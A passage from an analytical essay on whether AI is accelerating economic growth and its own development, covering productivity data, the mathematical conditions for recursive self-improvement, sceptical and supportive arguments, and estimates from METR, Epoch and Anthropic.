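The lab gave six of its twelve indicators positive ratings. It compares recent values with simulations in which each indicator fluctuates around its 2010 level, and rates anything in the top fifth as at least mild evidence. Chance alone would produce two or three positive ratings. But several of the indicators overlap, and the method also counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. The lab describes both of its "strong" indicators as continuing their historical upward trend, which is a rise in level rather than an acceleration.

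Interest rates differ from the other indicators because they reflect expectations. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders demand higher rates. The lab had earlier rated interest rates as neutral, and by July they were elevated. But government borrowing and other factors can also raise rates.

These figures show no rise in overall productivity growth that economists could attribute to AI. Philip Trammell, an economist on the project, sees little evidence of a rapid wave of automation in the macroeconomic data. *Kurzweilomics revisited*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, finds no obvious increase in American output growth between 2002 and 2024, and reports that Kurzweil admitted in 2024 that productivity was a puzzle.

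Forecasts of AI's effect over the next decade vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes the cautious view, though it accepts that AI's abilities have grown very rapidly and will continue to. Jones also expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

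Current data are not yet enough to distinguish between the two estimates. If annual TFP growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and a change counts as detected when it is twice the standard error of the new average, a lasting rise of 0.7 points would take about 18 years to detect, and a rise of 0.1 points would take 900. A rise of 5 points, as at the start of an economic explosion, would be detectable in the first year.

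## Whether progress speeds up further progress

In a feedback loop, better technology does some of the research that produces its successor. This makes progress accelerate only if each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. A technology can also improve quickly without this loop because people spend more on it every year, but then the improvement slows when spending stops growing. A feedback loop would show up in technology research before it affected productivity statistics.

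### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI does all the research on AI, using a fixed number of computers, and research speed is proportional to how good the AI is. Each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the work done so far) takes twice as much new work as the one before. The next doubling therefore takes less time if the last one made the AI more than twice as good, and more time if it made the AI less than twice as good.

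The following examples all start with a doubling of cumulative effort that takes 12 months:

| Effect of each doubling of effort on the AI | Months for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as good | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 | Acceleration |
| Twice as good | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 times as good | 12, 16, 21.3, 28.4 | Slowing growth |

In the accelerating case, the second doubling needs twice as much work, but the AI does it three times as fast, so it takes two thirds as long as the first. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. In the slowing case, the AI still does all the research and improves itself, but each doubling takes a third longer than the last.

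Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, because each further gain of the same percentage takes twice as much work as the one before. Falling research productivity, which economists have found in chips and in the American economy, therefore prevents acceleration only if it outweighs the growth in the AI's own research ability.

The condition can also be written as a ratio, as Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, does:

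R = χ · a / σ

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to larger gains in later generations of AI if *R* is above one, but its effect fades if *R* is below one. An AI that writes excellent code adds little to further progress if engineers cannot test the code quickly enough to use it.

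A feedback loop that stays below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. In one of Burtsev's simulations, AI takes 96 years without feedback to get four fifths of the way to a ceiling on its abilities. It takes 74 years with a loop that always stays below the threshold, and about five with the strongest loop he tried. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as forecasts. As AI approaches the ceiling, progress gets so hard that *R* falls below one again, so even a strong loop may last only until researchers exhaust a method.

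For growth to become infinite by a definite date, the time between generations of AI must also shrink fast enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that a process that advances in separate steps has a singularity only if the step times add up to a finite total while the gains add up to infinity. If training a new model always took at least three months, infinitely many generations would take forever. Progress could still be extremely fast, but there would be no finite-time singularity.

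### What a faster network could add

Suppose the engineers who design network equipment spend 10% of their time waiting for data to arrive. A network that is 1% faster then raises their output by about 0.1%. For this feedback alone to make progress accelerate, each doubling of cumulative research effort would have to make networks more than 1,000 times faster. After a 60-fold gain in speed, waiting would take up only about 0.2% of the engineers' time, so further gains would raise their output even less, and the speed increase required from each doubling would be far larger.

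A faster network could instead speed up a loop that runs through AI. If data transfer also takes up 10% of AI research time, a 60-fold faster network makes the research about 1.11 times as fast. In the slowing case above, the first three doublings would then take 10.8, 14.4 and 19.2 months instead of 12, 16 and 21.3. Each doubling would come sooner but still take a third longer than the last. In Burtsev's simplest model, baseline research speed in general likewise has no effect on whether *R* is above one.

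Networks might do more by spreading improvements between organizations. Burtsev shows that several laboratories can together exceed the threshold even when each is below it, because an advance in one improves the others' tools and some of the benefit returns to the first. In his examples, an open group of laboratories moved from a middle to a high level of ability in 2.8 years with 20% less effort than closed laboratories, which took 6.1 years. But ideas spread between laboratories through publications, shared software and recruitment, so more bandwidth helps only where slow data transfer delays the exchange. It also doesn't stop companies from keeping their methods secret.

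Better network hardware could also ease a shortage of computing capacity, since large AI systems need fast connections as well as power and cooling. Companies could then deploy more capable systems, but this would strengthen the loop only if the extra capacity also made AI more useful in research or shortened the time between models.

### Thorstad's case for scepticism

Thorstad argues that supporters of the singularity hypothesis have not justified its growth assumptions, which can be very strong. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence takes seven and a half months to double for the first time. It reaches a thousand times its starting level shortly before the end of month 18, when the curve goes to infinity. Thorstad considers such claims improbable from the start, so he wants strong evidence for them, not just a demonstration that they are physically possible.

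Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar bought roughly half as much growth. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves.

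This is a good argument against assuming that fast progress will continue automatically, but it does not show which side of the threshold AI is on. Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement. But the abilities of the machines doing the research also compound over those cycles, and in the accelerating case above they grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

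He also points to bottlenecks. In his example, a tenth of a process cannot speed up, so by Amdahl's law the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Improving hardware also requires mines, factories and power plants, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Shrinking transistors runs into physical limits too, since the smallest are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These arguments are strongest against growth over many orders of magnitude. The bottleneck in his example would still allow AI research to become ten times faster, which would compress ten years of progress into one.

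Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

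As with chess ratings, this result depends on the scale. The scale matters less when we consider the complete loop, which includes both how much computing it takes to gain a point of performance and how much research that point makes possible. If each point on a scale takes more computing to gain, it may also make more research possible. The evidence from Thompson and colleagues covers only the computing needed to gain a point.

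Chalmers defended the opposite view, that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose small advantage in design ability let him design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that Turing's advantage in designing machines may not have been small, and that many equally intelligent people could not have done the same work. The example cannot show that returns stay high through many generations of machines.

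### The reply and its model

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson respond partly by defending their weak version of the hypothesis, which they think is much less vulnerable to such objections. A separate talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, takes a similar position: the most extreme scenarios are "highly improbable", but it is credible that AI could change in ways that matter for safety within a short time.

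Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version with data on software and a growth model in which research gets harder as it progresses. An important quantity in the model is the return to research, *r*, which we can think of as how many times a technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the table above, *r* is about 1.6 in the accelerating case, 1 in the exponential case and 0.6 in the slowing case.

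The estimates of *r* are uncertain. In a discussion of the draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter checked the figures for linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints. The draft gave an *r* of 1.51, but the commenter read a central estimate of 1.08 in the original study. Kirk-Giannini acknowledged an error and said he had meant to use a simpler estimate of 1.66 because he distrusted the study's more complex model. He also corrected the bottom of the 90% range from 0.082 to 0.82. The top is 2.42, so the range includes both slowing and accelerating growth.

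The model also depends on an assumption about how much research better AI can do. By default, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software. This means the exponent of the relationship, γ (gamma), is 1. In the simple loop above, growth accelerates only if *r* times γ exceeds 1, so with an *r* of 1.66, γ would have to be above 0.6.

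The commenter doubted that γ is close to 1, because copies of the same AI would share ideas and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered with an imaginary researcher called Ava. A laboratory that keeps hiring people eventually has to accept less talented ones, but every copy of Ava would be as talented as the original, and the copies could learn different things and work on different problems. The commenter agreed that a few copies might increase output in proportion, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to suffer from groupthink.

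Neither side had experimental evidence that settled the matter. The reply shows that acceleration is plausible under some measured values of *r*, provided copies of an AI can replace a varied group of researchers.

### An estimate of the loop in AI

The most detailed attempt to measure the loop is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists. They divide it into three links:

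1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so that training a model of a given ability takes less computing.
2. More efficient algorithms make AI models more capable.
3. More capable models add to research effort.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which the result changes when its input rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the three elasticities. If the product is above one, progress in AI accelerates even if staff and computing don't grow.

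They estimate the first link from growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and computing, which gives an elasticity of about 1. For the second link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many tests of AI models. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. The loop is therefore self-sustaining only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

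The third link is the least certain. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When that older model was released in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a doubling every eight points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

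They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. Research also needs computing as well as people, so faster engineering raises total research effort by less than the engineers' speedup.

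A higher estimate of algorithmic progress could move the result toward acceleration. Epoch's Anson Ho estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. If research inputs still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7% per point. The estimate from Anthropic's engineers would then exceed the threshold. The conclusion that AI has not reached the threshold therefore depends on which published estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

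The paper also describes another way to estimate the third link, using the share of research spending that goes to running AI models and the value of better models compared with more copies of them. That share would have to be between half and all of research spending to reach the threshold, based on the paper's figures for the value of better models. The companies do not publish the share, and those figures are several years old and combine two studies of different tasks.

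METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the co-authors, calls the estimate "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Where the loop could weaken

AI might speed up only some parts of its own development. Suppose training a model requires two processes and AI improves only one of them. As that process gets cheaper, the other takes up a growing share of the total cost, and the gains fade as they do under Amdahl's law. Some components are also close to their limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

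Experiments need computing as well as ideas. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. An AI that proposed ten times as many experiments would still need the computers to run them. Improvements in algorithms may also depend on the scale of computing. One study found algorithmic efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. If new algorithms show their full benefit only at a larger scale, AI that discovered them could not keep accelerating progress on a fixed number of computers.

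A test by METR measured AI's contribution more directly. It used NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements had made its training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, costing $2,500, though it called the figure very uncertain. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the already improved program and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because the easy improvements had already been made, but a self-reinforcing loop would have to keep working under those conditions.

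Companies' own research offers more support for the loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude models from 2025 did better than the human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In other tests, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

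### What the trends in AI show

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The rate has been roughly steady since. The best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year. Progress did accelerate, but a self-sustaining loop would keep increasing the rate rather than raise it once.

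Growth in inputs could account for the current rate of progress. By the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add 9 to 10 points annually, and a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency would add another 7. The total of 16 to 17 points is slightly above the observed rate. The calculation is rough because reliable figures for training compute are scarce after 2024, but it leaves no progress that only a stronger feedback loop could explain.

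METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. It rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. Later estimates by other groups are closer to four months. By either recent figure, the horizon has grown faster than exponentially since 2019.

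METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview has already reached "at least 16 hours". The test therefore stops giving precise results just as models are becoming able to do research that takes several days. If the horizon began to double every month, METR would need longer tasks to detect it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at the company first wrote all the code themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later used AI agents that write and edit whole files. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. The company later put the share of research led by Claude at 26% in August 2026. That measure is closer to what a feedback loop requires, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

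Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the remaining work, so the true gain could be larger, but the share of research that AI leads does not directly measure the speed of research.

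In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* why the data did not show one, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The disagreement is partly about definitions. METR notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require the feedback to be strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. Amodei's claim is well supported under the broader definition, but Naam's doubt is reasonable if the feedback must be that strong.

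### Telling a loop from higher spending

Spending on AI research has risen so fast that it could mask a feedback loop or be mistaken for one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's AI use rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Companies presumably pay for this because it helps, so the increase is some evidence that the third link is getting stronger. But the increase is also a large new input, and progress that depends on it would slow if spending levelled off.

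Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. More money and computing can produce rapid progress even when *R* is below one. A loop that has just passed the threshold may at first be too slow to notice, especially if each new model takes many months to build.

The main measures would respond differently to a one-time gain in speed, to rising spending and to a loop. The table assumes that research inputs were previously growing at a constant rate:

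| Measure | One-time gain in research speed | Faster growth in spending | Self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index | Steeper for a time, then back to the old slope | Steeper for as long as spending keeps growing faster | Slope keeps rising |
| Time horizon | Doubling time shorter for a time | Doubling time shorter for as long as spending keeps growing faster | Doubling time keeps shrinking, until the tests reach their ceiling |
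| Share of research led by AI | Need not change | May rise as companies buy more AI labour | Likely to rise, but cannot exceed 100% |
| Progress with staff and computing held fixed | Faster at first, then slowing | Slowing | Accelerating |

If a 60-fold faster network made AI research 1.11 times as fast, it would produce a one-time gain. With a return to research of 1, algorithms would be about 11% more efficient than otherwise, which is worth roughly 0.7 points on the capabilities index. At 15 points a year, AI would be about two and a half weeks ahead of schedule, ignoring any further feedback, and would then continue at its previous rate.

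Only the last measure in the table distinguishes a feedback loop from the effect of higher spending. No company has tested for the loop by holding its staff and computing fixed, so researchers have to estimate its strength from how much each new model adds to research. Surveys of engineers are a poor substitute because they measure how much AI helps in total, whereas the strength of the loop depends on how much more the newest model helps than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomized trial to measure that difference. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ by one point, so for Anthropic to pass their threshold in that step, research would have had to be about 15% more productive with the newer model than with the older one.
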